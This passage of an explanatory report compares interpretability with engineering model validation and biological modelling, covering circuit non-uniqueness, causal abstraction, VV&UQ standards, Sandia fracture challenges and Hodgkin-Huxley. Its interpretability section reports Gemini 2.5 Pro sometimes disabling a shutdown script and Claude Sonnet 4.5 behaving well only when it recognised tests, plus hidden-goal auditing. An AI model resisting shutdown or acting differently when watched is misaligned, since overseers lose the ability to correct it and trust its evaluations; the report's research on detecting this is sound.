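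Rhythms classed as "similar" can still differ. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes two sets of simulated circuits. In the first, circuits that met the basic definition of the rhythm fired in eight different orders. The second set also required similar timing, and all its circuits fired in the same order. Even under this stricter definition, seven of the circuits' 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of the permitted range.

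Results from leeches are less clear. The timing of the leech's heartbeat differs from animal to animal, and *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* concludes that differences in connection strength can explain much of this variation without any difference in the neurons' own properties. Some variation between animals may therefore change the behaviour rather than produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism.

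A biologist could reasonably call most of these crab circuits one mechanism with different settings. The same cells inhibit one another in the same rhythm, and only the amounts differ. In artificial networks, however, researchers have found rival explanations that differ on the steps of the computation.

### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether interpretability's own criteria lead to a single explanation. Since nobody can list every possible explanation of a large network, they trained tiny networks. The first had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

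There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler steps, and this table shows two. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first answer is yes and the second is no. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either answer is yes.

| Inputs | Either is 1 | Both are 1 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 | XOR |
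|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers look for such steps inside a network in two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tested both. The circuit-first approach is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, then interpret its neurons. The team ran every possible circuit on its own and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. An interpretation was valid only if applying the gate to the interpreted inputs gave the same answer as running the neuron and interpreting its output. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

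The algorithm-first approach starts with a proposed algorithm and searches for neurons that carry out its steps. Researchers test a match by activation patching. Suppose they think a neuron records whether both inputs are 1. They run the network on (1, 0), but replace that neuron's activation with its value from a run on (1, 1). In the algorithm, "either" is still 1 and "both" has become 1, so the output should change from 1 to 0. The share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's is called interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching their steps to neurons that scored a perfect 1, including at least one for each algorithm.

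As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. No network had just one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one match between an algorithm and neurons. The circuit-first counts are underestimates because the team had to skip the larger circuits.

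The raw counts still make the disagreement look larger than it is, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. If a network contains a spare pathway, both locations may be correct, and the mistake would be to claim that either is the only one. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise the team added, so there are few cases where two explanations could make different predictions. But two different algorithms both matched perfectly, regardless of how explanations are counted.

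We don't know whether the problem is as bad in large models. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But the team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

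### When the mapping does the computing

The algorithm-first tests rest on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables such that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability, partly to keep researchers from giving plausible explanations that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

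Matching each variable to its own neurons is too strict for networks that spread information over many neurons. Researchers therefore allow the mapping to transform a layer's activations first. A test then has four steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs and transform the activations of one layer in both runs.
2. Copy the transformed numbers that represent one of the algorithm's variables from the second run into the first.
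3. Reverse the transformation to get ordinary activations again.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the algorithm's prediction.

Researchers train the transformation to make the network's outputs agree with the predictions as often as possible. They usually restrict it to a linear one, such as a rotation, because they assume that networks store information along directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the transformation to be linear.

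Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction. They proved that any algorithm that performs a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs it, at least when researchers change variables only to values that some input can produce. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
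- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in each layer to match the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the mapping can succeed because each input produces a distinct pattern of activations. An unrestricted mapping can use that pattern to identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and set activations that lead to the same output. The network itself never has to carry out the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs.

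The team therefore tried to learn mappings between networks and algorithms. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Pythia language models with random weights can't do this task, so the proof doesn't cover them. With a flexible non-linear mapping, they still scored perfect interchange intervention accuracy on held-out test data.

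Linear mappings were far more informative. In the largest model tested, with 410 million weights, their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only once training was complete. The most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

Flexible mappings didn't always succeed. In another experiment, a small network judged whether two pairs of items were alike in the same way, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. Non-linear mappings aligned it almost perfectly with two algorithms that compare the pairs. A third algorithm, which copies the first item and then does everything else in one step, scored about 50% with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their mapping was too small for that algorithm, since further tests suggested the network does retain the first item. So in practice the result depends on the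 algorithm and on how powerful a mapping researchers can train.

They call the choice a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss anything a network stores nonlinearly, and several recent studies have found concepts stored that way. But if they allow any mapping, success is no evidence for an explanation. Researchers have not agreed on how complex a mapping should be, and those who used probes argued over the same question for years without settling it.

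### Features that depend on the random start

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because two training runs on the same activations can start from different random weights and end with different features. Suppose a layer represents the time of day as a position on a circle, like the hour hand of a clock, and every position is equally common. If an autoencoder covers the circle with six features, one run might place them at 12, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 o'clock, and another at 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. By symmetry, both sets reconstruct the activations equally well and use equally few features at a time.

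A researcher who saw only the first run might conclude that the network has a "two o'clock" feature. The second run has no feature there, and its nearest ones are 30 degrees away on either side. More data wouldn't help the researcher choose between the two sets, because nothing in the network makes one more correct than the other. Both runs show that the activations form a circle.

A researcher can look for this problem by training a second autoencoder from a different random start. For each feature in the first, she finds the most similar direction in the second and reports how many have a close match. Features that appear in only one run need other evidence before anyone treats them as part of the network. Even a close match does not prove that the network uses the feature, because the two autoencoders share a design and may share its biases.

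### What to do when several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies depending on why different mechanisms fit the same evidence. If researchers allow so many kinds of explanation that some are bound to fit, they should allow fewer. If the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, researchers should use more varied interventions.

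Sutter's language-model results support the first remedy, because linear mappings distinguished a trained network from an untrained one and unrestricted mappings did not. Restricting the mappings to linear ones is still an assumption about the network, and researchers should report it as one. Preferring the simplest explanation is also a restriction, but it often fails to single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. If either part A or part B alone is enough for a behaviour, a circuit containing only A is as simple and as faithful as one containing only B.

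More interventions do help in that system. Removing A and B together exposes the redundancy, and a researcher can then replace the two single-circuit accounts with a better one, "A or B". Neuroscientists can use this approach on circuits that produce the same rhythm. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons can shift their timing and so reveal how strongly they are connected.

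The biologist's drug showed that an intervention is useful only if the rival explanations predict different results. White's experiments suggest that an intervention can also mislead if it pushes a system into an unusual state, where details that hardly matter in normal use may affect the result. An explanation could then fail a test that has little to do with the behaviour it was meant to explain. The same can happen when a patch creates activations that never occur in normal runs.

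Researchers who can't narrow the explanations down to one can report all that remain. For the crab's stomach rhythm, *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a method that estimates the whole distribution of parameter values consistent with the data, across 31 parameters. Researchers can use it to study how a change in one parameter can make up for a change in another. Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, but a researcher can repeat her search with different data, settings and random starts, and report how often each component appears, though this would still miss explanations that her search method never finds.

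She can also limit her claim to what all the remaining explanations share. For the protein, that is the product of the two rates, and for Brown's model it is the set of predictions that hardly vary across the possible parameters. Circuits need more care because the parts they share might not work on their own. Suppose three circuits fit equally well, one with parts A, B and D, one with A, C and D, and one with all four. They share only A and D, but the safe claim is that the behaviour uses A, D and at least one of B and C.

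The explanations that fit the evidence may have only something trivial in common. If there is no limit on how an algorithm can be mapped onto the network, every algorithm that performs the task fits, and these algorithms share only their behaviour. So a researcher has to restrict the explanations before she can learn anything from what they share, and her conclusion depends on whether that restriction is justified.

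Some researchers accept several explanations, as long as each is useful for prediction or control. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same result for every possible experiment. Rival circuits, however, have been shown to match only on the tests already run. An engineer trying to stop a behaviour might remove a circuit that explains it perfectly, then find that a second circuit still produces it.

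## How do engineers decide that a model can be trusted for a purpose?

A second circuit that could spoil an attempt to remove a behaviour from a network may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the network's next answer. Engineers who rely on computer simulations also judge a model by how well it suits its purpose, and they have written standards for doing so.

Many of these standards come from ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* adds uncertainty quantification to verification and validation. Uncertainty quantification means working out how much a result changes when the numerical settings and physical inputs vary.

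### Starting from the decision

Suppose a company is designing an engine and wants to know whether its existing pump will keep the coolant below 100 °C. Deciding whether to use that pump is the model's context of use. It determines what the engineers need to predict, which is the coolant's temperature as it leaves the engine, and how much error is acceptable. If the model predicts around 85 °C, an error of 5 degrees won't change the choice of pump, but the same error might be far too large if the company wanted to use the model to set a thermostat.

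The model consists of equations for the flow of heat and liquid, which a computer solves approximately by dividing the engine into small cells. Before comparing the result with a real engine, the engineers verify it. They look for mistakes in the code by running it on a problem simple enough to have an exact solution. Then they check whether the cells are small enough by repeating the engine calculation with smaller ones:

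| Cell size | Predicted temperature | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 100 °C | – |
| 2 mm | 88 °C | 12 degrees |
| 1 mm | 85 °C | 3 degrees |

Halving the cell size cut the change to a quarter, from 12 degrees to 3. If the pattern continues, the next changes will be 0.75, 0.19 and so on, adding up to 1 degree. That puts the exact solution of the equations at about 84 °C, so the engineers can keep the 1 mm result and allow 1 degree for numerical error. They can also use the pattern to check the code, because in theory many numerical methods should show this fourfold reduction. If the change only halves each time with such a method, there is probably a bug.

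### Comparing the model with a measurement

The equations may still be wrong about real engines, so the engineers build one and measure 81 °C. ASME's standard V&V 20 defines the comparison error as the simulation result minus the measured value:

E = S − D = 85 − 81 = 4

This difference mixes the error the engineers care about, which comes from the model's assumptions, with three others. One is the numerical error. Another comes from inputs that they don't know exactly, such as the flow rate of the coolant. They can estimate its size by running the simulation many times with randomly varied inputs, an approach that ASME (2026) teaches in its introductory course. The last is the error in the measurement itself. If the standard uncertainties from these sources are 1, 2 and 2 degrees, then the validation uncertainty is

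u = √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3

The error due to the model's assumptions is therefore 4 ± 3 degrees, or between 1 and 7. This calculation assumes that the three errors are independent. The standard uncertainty of 3 degrees is one standard deviation, so if the errors are normally distributed, the range has about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. Doubling the range's width gives about 95% confidence and a range from −2 to 10, which includes zero. The model probably predicts temperatures a few degrees too high, but the engineers haven't ruled out that it is correct. This is good enough for choosing the pump, because even at the ends of the wider range, the coolant in the tested engine would be at 75 °C or 87 °C.

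A small comparison error is not enough to pass a model, because a less precise experiment can make the model look better. If the thermometer were uncertain by 12 degrees, the validation uncertainty would also be about 12, and a difference of 4 degrees could come from that uncertainty alone. The formula also shows where more work would help. Eliminating the numerical error would reduce the validation uncertainty only from 3 to 2.8, while halving the measurement uncertainty would reduce it to 2.4.

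A model's agreement with one test of a complete engine is weak evidence for the model, because errors in its parts can cancel out. A model that overestimates both the heat from the engine and the cooling from the radiator could give the right temperature on a test bench but the wrong one on a mountain road. Engineers therefore check the model against the radiator alone, then against the radiator with the pump and hoses, and then against the whole engine. They can't skip the last stage, because some behaviour appears only when the parts act together. London's Millennium Bridge, for example, swayed when the first crowds walked across it.

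### Leaving the tested range

The company may later want to use its model for a larger engine in a hotter country. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, distinguishes "traveling" uncertainties, which come from the model and still apply under new conditions, from "non-traveling" ones, which come from the validation experiment. The thermometer's error doesn't carry over to predictions for the new engine, but the error from a poor equation for boiling coolant does, and it may be larger at higher temperatures.

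Engineers also distinguish variation from ignorance. Engines of the same design differ slightly, and engineers can measure how much. But they may not know whether customers will drive with a certain valve open or shut. If they give each case a probability of one half and average the two temperatures, they get a temperature that occurs in neither case. Reporting both temperatures is safer, although it makes the stated uncertainty larger.

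In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. While the crew were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage using a model based on tests with debris hundreds of times smaller. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. NASA later issued a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009. Under this standard, analysts rate the support for a result on several counts, including verification, validation, the quality of the inputs and the model's history of use. The decision-maker sees these ratings together with the prediction.

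### How much evidence is enough?

Another ASME standard, V&V 40, bases the amount of evidence a model needs on the model risk. This risk combines how heavily the decision depends on the model, compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

Suppose engineers simulate how a heart pump damages red blood cells. They might use the simulation to choose which of three prototypes to build first. A wrong choice would waste some money, and later laboratory tests would expose it, so comparing the simulation with one existing pump may be enough. But if they use the simulation to replace those tests for a pump that will keep patients alive for years, hardly anything else would catch a mistake. They should then check it against experiments with real blood across the pump's full range of speeds, estimate the uncertainties, and set the required accuracy before seeing the results.

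The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes this approach to simulations that manufacturers submit as evidence about medical devices. Its *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a risk-informed framework. Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, described the draft version as a nine-step procedure based heavily on V&V 40. No formula converts a level of risk into a number of tests, so careful reviewers can still disagree. But their disagreement is about a particular decision and its consequences, which is easier to settle than whether a model is good in general.

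The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that it does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. A likely reason is that laws such as the conservation of energy still hold outside the tested range and give engineers some basis for extrapolating, whereas nobody knows of comparable laws for what a trained network will do on unfamiliar inputs.

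### Predicting the result before anyone knows it

Engineers usually validate models on cases whose outcome they already know, which lets them adjust a model, perhaps without noticing, until it matches that outcome. Sandia prevented this by asking teams to predict, before seeing any results, how pieces of metal would break.

The first challenge, held in 2012, used a flat steel specimen with a notch and several holes in an arrangement nobody had tested before. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, Kramer and colleagues, 2013) reports the predictions of 13 teams. The teams received drawings of the specimen and standard test data for the same steel, and had four months to predict the crack's path and the force needed to start it.

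Three laboratories tested 16 specimens. In 12 of them, the crack ran through one hole to reach a second, and in the other four it went directly to the second. Each team predicted one of these two paths, and nearly all predicted a force for the first crack that fell within the scatter of the measurements. Overall, though, the predictions varied much more than the measurements.

Tiny machining errors probably explain the two paths. According to the drawing, the gap between the notch and the first hole should have been two-thirds as wide as the gap between the notch and the second. Among the 13 specimens for which Boyce and colleagues list measurements, this ratio was between 0.65 and 0.69 in the three that cracked directly and between 0.61 and 0.64 in the ten that took the detour. The error in the gap was always less than a tenth of a millimetre. A team that predicted the direct path may therefore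 have been right about the specimen in the drawing but wrong about most of the specimens Sandia tested. No team had systematically varied the dimensions within the permitted tolerances before submitting its predictions.

For the second challenge, Sandia gave the teams the measured dimensions. Boyce, Kramer and colleagues (2016), in *The second Sandia Fracture Challenge*, describe how 14 teams predicted the tearing of a titanium alloy sheet at two speeds. These were the results for the greatest force the sheet would bear, leaving out one team that had made an arithmetic mistake:

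| Speed | Measured range | Lowest prediction | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 19,410–19,870 N | 19,320 N | 24,231 N |
| Fast | 20,317–20,660 N | 20,310 N | 33,600 N |

The lowest predictions were very close to the measurements, but the highest would have been dangerous in a real design because they overestimated the sheet's strength. Half the teams predicted all the requested forces to within about 10% of the measured range, and five of those seven also predicted the crack's path correctly at both speeds.

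The teams were less successful at judging their own uncertainty. Of their 84 force predictions, 17 had a central estimate within the measured range. In another 16, the estimate missed but the team's stated bounds overlapped the range. The other 51, or 61%, missed altogether. Boyce and colleagues give a failure rate of 77% for the bounds, but they count a bounded prediction as a failure even if its central estimate was right. Bounds could also be too wide to be useful. One team's central estimate for a force was within 30 newtons of the measured range, but its bounds ran from 10,058 to 24,983 newtons.

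Some of the errors had little to do with the physics of fracture. Several teams modeled the sheet as too stiff because they did not let it rotate freely on the pins that held it. The team missing from the table had read the force at one point of its simulated boundary instead of adding up the forces at every point, so its answers were about ten times too small. More detailed simulations did not consistently do better. For decisions that involve human lives, Boyce and colleagues recommend that at least two teams make independent predictions.

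The third challenge used 3D-printed steel with internal cavities. In *The third Sandia fracture challenge*, Kramer, Boyce and colleagues (2019) report that all 21 teams correctly predicted where the crack would start and its nominal path. The teams generally did better than in earlier rounds, which Kramer and colleagues attribute partly to lessons from those rounds. That is plausible, but the specimen was different each time, and the third one may have been easier to predict. Seven of the teams also came from one university class and had shared some information.

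### The objection that nobody can validate a model

Even in a laboratory, differences of hundredths of a millimetre that no team had allowed for seem to have determined how a small piece of steel broke. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz had argued more generally in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that successful predictions can confirm a model of a natural system to some degree but never prove it true. Natural systems are open, so someone who models groundwater, for example, can never know every property of the rock or everything that will flow in. If the model's prediction fails, any of its many assumptions could be at fault. If it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled, or a different model might have fitted just as well, as with the cell models whose parameters nobody could determine. Oreskes and her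 co-authors objected to the word "validated" because it suggests to the public that somebody has proved the model true.

Engineers can accept nearly all of this. Their standards define validation as estimating how accurate a model is for a particular use, and the V&V 20 calculation estimates the model's error without establishing that the model is true. This reply is good when the intended use resembles the tests and engineers can repeat them, but poor for a model of how a nuclear waste site will behave over 10,000 years, since nobody can test that in time. The worry about the word "validated" is also justified in practice, because people may remember that a model was validated long after they have forgotten the conditions of the tests.

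A neural network is a closed system in one respect, because a developer knows every weight and can record every input to an experiment. But she can't list everything that users will type after release. An explanation that is exactly right on the tested prompts may therefore be wrong on others, which is the problem that Oreskes and her co-authors described.

### Interpretability with a purpose

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and towards research chosen for its expected usefulness. Robert Wiblin interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, and reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends that researchers start from a real goal, such as catching a model that is secretly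 working against its developers, and then choose a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first.

The team had learned this from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which occupied much of 2024. It had mostly measured how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but the team could not say how small the error had to be because nobody had specified what the autoencoder was for. It learned more by testing autoencoders on specific tasks. It expected classifiers built on their features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders were more useful for finding things that nobody had known to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing.

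Another project relied only on the model's behaviour and written reasoning. The researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems in a computer terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown had confused it. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. This supports their explanation, though a firm instruction might also suppress a real tendency to resist. A stronger test would use a case where the two explanations predict different behaviour.

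One commenter on the team's post objected that Newton and Darwin could never have foreseen the uses of their discoveries, so research that must justify itself in advance will miss the most important ones. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The team conceded that the first commenter might be right and wants part of the field to continue basic research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods that examine a model's internals require more resources than those that use only its inputs and outputs. If researchers judge both by the same score, they will keep the internal methods that improve the score, which may not be the ones that lead to understanding.

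Engineering partly supports both sides. The coolant model is useful because the engineers fixed a purpose and measured the model's error, but it relies on heat-flow equations that physicists worked out long before anyone needed to cool an engine. Those equations also make it reasonable to use the model somewhat outside the tested range. The DeepMind team expects future AI models to differ from today's in important ways, so it will need to extrapolate too. The critics have the stronger case on this point, because a high score on a current task is a poor basis for extrapolation.

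The team itself points out another risk of proxy tasks. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. The more often researchers adjust a method to improve its score on a task, the less reliably that score predicts how the method will do on other tasks. In engineering terms, they have used the task to calibrate the method and need a new task to validate it. Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, largely avoids this problem by using objective tasks as a final check rather than as a guide during research.

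The nearest equivalent to Sandia's challenges is an exercise that Marks and colleagues ran. Some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover the goal without being told what it was. The second group couldn't adjust its methods to a known answer, so its success or failure is better evidence of how well those methods work than a result on a familiar benchmark would be.

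### Internal evidence in a release decision

Anthropic used interpretability in this way in 2025, before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations connected with this recognition and subtracted it while the model retook the tests. The rate rose to about 8%.

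The behavioural tests alone would have given false reassurance, so the internal evidence was valuable. That evidence came from basic steering (adding or subtracting a direction), and Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites it as a case where this simple method worked better than more complicated techniques.

The 8% is harder to interpret than the coolant result. The engineers could compare their simulation with a thermometer reading, but Anthropic had no independent measurement of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, or lower if the subtraction disturbed the model in other ways. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would show how much disturbance alone contributes. The 8% is good evidence that 0% was wrong,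 but it is not a reliable estimate of the rate in users' conversations.

V&V 40's two considerations explain why that was enough. The evidence gave Anthropic a reason to investigate further, and a false alarm would have wasted some time. Using internal evidence to declare a model safe is riskier. If the rate had stayed at 0% after the subtraction, the model might have been well behaved, or the team might have subtracted the wrong direction. A developer who relied mainly on that result to release a powerful model would need much stronger support for it, including tests on models known to behave badly only when unobserved.

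A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and the evidence needed for each safeguard depends on how much the argument relies on it. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades. An AI developer could include a probe for deception as one of several safeguards, or could rest the whole argument on it. The second developer would need far more evidence that the same probe works.

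### Which steps interpretability has, and which it lacks

| Engineering step | Closest counterpart in interpretability |
|---|---|
| Context of use | Proxy tasks, usually without a stated limit on acceptable error |
| Verification against exact solutions | Networks with planted mechanisms |
| Validation from parts to whole | Tests of single features and circuits, with no agreed way to combine them |
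| Uncertainty quantification | Repeated runs with new data or random starts, but no standard calculation |
| Blind prediction | Exercises with hidden goals |
| A stated range of validity | No common practice |
| Evidence in proportion to risk | No agreed scale |

Interpretability also has no good equivalent of shrinking the cells in the engine simulation, which makes the answer settle towards one value. When researchers enlarge a sparse autoencoder, its features split into finer ones, and nobody has shown that they settle on a final set. A researcher can still check whether the conclusion she needs stays the same across autoencoder sizes. If three sizes lead to the same prediction about the model's behaviour, the splitting may not matter for her purpose.

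She could also calculate an uncertainty in the style of V&V 20. Suppose a circuit reproduces 90% of a network's behaviour, with a standard uncertainty of 3 percentage points from the choice of prompts and 4 from the random start of the search. If these are independent, the total is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The choice between replacing ablated components with zero and replacing them with their average isn't random variation, so it doesn't belong in this sum. If one choice gives 90% and the other 60%, she should report both, as the engineers reported the temperature with the valve open and with it shut.

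Stating a range of validity takes even less work. If a circuit was tested only on short English sentences with two names, anyone who cites it should say so. Other researchers could then choose prompts outside that range, write down what the circuit predicts for each, and only then run the network. Each of Sandia's blind tests took months and several laboratories, but for many networks a test like this would take an afternoon.

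## How well have models built from the parts predicted cells and brains?

Engineers can model an engine's cooling with equations that physicists worked out long ago. But biologists who want to calculate how a cell or brain behaves from its parts have to measure most of those parts themselves, and guess or adjust the values they can't measure. The model may then match the data only because of those adjustments, so it helps to ask what its builders measured, what they fitted, what they predicted and how accurate the predictions were.

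### The speed of a nerve impulse

A nerve impulse is a brief change in the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane that travels along the fibre. Ions (charged atoms) produce it by crossing the membrane. The voltage controls how easily ions cross, and the crossing ions change the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, broke this feedback loop with a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at a chosen value while an experimenter measures the current. They worked on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is about half a millimetre wide, enough to fit an electrode inside.

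They treated the membrane as an electrical circuit:

I = C dV/dt + g_Na(V − V_Na) + g_K(V − V_K) + g_L(V − V_L)

I is the total current, V is the voltage measured from its resting value, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Each g is a conductance, which measures how easily sodium (Na), potassium (K) or other ions (L, for "leak") cross the membrane. V_Na, V_K and V_L are the voltages at which the sodium, potassium and leak currents stop.

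When the experimenters changed the voltage, the potassium conductance rose after a delay, but when they restored the voltage, it began to fall at once. Hodgkin and Huxley described this with two equations:

g_K = ḡ_K n⁴  
dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

ḡ_K is the largest possible conductance. The equations would make physical sense if potassium could cross only where four particles were all in position. Then n is the share of particles in position, and α and β are the rates at which particles arrive and leave, which depend on the voltage. Suppose that shortly after the voltage changes, each particle has a 40% chance of having arrived. The chance that all four have arrived is 0.4⁴, or less than 3%, so the conductance has hardly begun to rise. If instead all four start in position and each has a 40% chance of having left, the chance that all four remain is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so most of the conductance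 has already gone. The sodium equation uses a third power and an extra term, because the sodium conductance dies away even while the voltage stays at its new value.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the rates that best matched the clamp data at each voltage, then found smooth formulas for how the rates vary with voltage. In one fibre, n was 0.315 at rest, which gives 1% of the maximum potassium conductance, and a change of 100 millivolts raised n to 0.953, which gives 82%. A fifth or sixth power of n might have matched the initial delay better, but Hodgkin and Huxley didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

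They then used the equations to calculate an impulse, which had played no part in this fitting. For a travelling impulse, the speed is

θ = √(Ka / 2RC)

where a is the fibre's radius, R is the electrical resistivity of its contents and K depends only on the membrane. They found K by trial. With a wrong value, the calculated voltage ran off towards plus or minus infinity instead of returning to rest. The value that worked, together with the radius, resistivity and capacity they had measured in one particular fibre, gave a speed of 18.8 metres a second. The impulse in that fibre travelled at 21.2 metres a second, so the prediction was about 11% too low.

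The equations also predicted that a sudden voltage change of about 6 millivolts would be enough to start an impulse, and the measured figure was about 8. They correctly predicted a short period after each impulse when a second stimulus has almost no effect. However, the calculated impulse had too sharp a peak, and the model predicted too little sodium exchange and too much potassium exchange across the membrane.

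### Why the fit did not reveal the gate

Hodgkin and Huxley warned that their account of moving particles was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane". They had already given up a plausible mechanism they suggested with Bernard Katz in 1949, in which a negatively charged molecule carried sodium across the membrane. It matched the relation between voltage and sodium current about 0.2 milliseconds after a voltage change. But it also implied a large outward current before the inward one, and they found no sign of it.

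Their new clamp data couldn't distinguish between several mechanisms either, just as measuring a protein's output can't separate the two rates that produce it. The sodium conductance rose by a factor of about 2.7 for every 4 millivolts, whereas a particle with a single charge would need about 25 millivolts for the same increase. The gate therefore behaved as if it had about six charges. One molecule with six charges would explain this, but so would six molecules with one charge each, or a long molecule with three positive charges at one end and three negative at the other.

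*The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that the 1952 description was purely mathematical and never mentioned ion channels, the proteins through which the ions pass. Biologists needed new instruments to find them. According to *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann used the patch clamp to confirm in 1976 that the channels exist, and Roderick MacKinnon and his co-workers crystallised a potassium channel in 1998, which made its structure visible. Other experiments showed that the sodium gate's inactivation depends on its opening, which contradicted a detail of the equations, since they treat the two as independent.

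The predicted speed depends on how much current flows at each voltage and moment, so Hodgkin and Huxley didn't need to get these details right to predict it. They had a well-tested mechanism for the currents, with sodium flowing in and potassium flowing out, but their model of the gate described what it did without explaining how. Similarly, a researcher could find a formula for an attention head's outputs and use it to predict a language model's answers without knowing how the head computes those outputs.

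### A whole bacterium in a computer

In 2012 Karr and colleagues published the first model that aimed to include every gene of known function in an organism, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*. They divided the cell's activity into 28 submodels, such as metabolism and DNA replication, and used whatever mathematics suited each one. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells* (Georgouli, Yeom and colleagues, 2023), each submodel runs separately for a short period, such as one second, and then all of them update 16 shared sets of variables, including the amounts of each molecule. The cycle repeats until the cell divides. The model has about 1,900 parameters, drawn from more than 900 publications, but Georgouli and colleagues say that less than 30% of the parameters come from experimental measurements.

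*Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that 128 simulated cells agreed with experiments on doubling time, chemical composition and gene expression. It also reports that the model successfully predicted the flow of carbon through the cell's central metabolism and the distribution of RNA and protein levels.

The best-known test was to delete one gene at a time and see whether the simulated cell could still divide. *Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models* (Rees-Garbutt, Chalkley and colleagues, 2020) reports that the model was right about 79% of the time. This is only a modest improvement over calling every gene essential, which would be right 73% of the time, since *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* lists 382 of this bacterium's 525 genes as essential. The comparison is rough because the model covers only some of the genes, and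 the essential share among those may differ.

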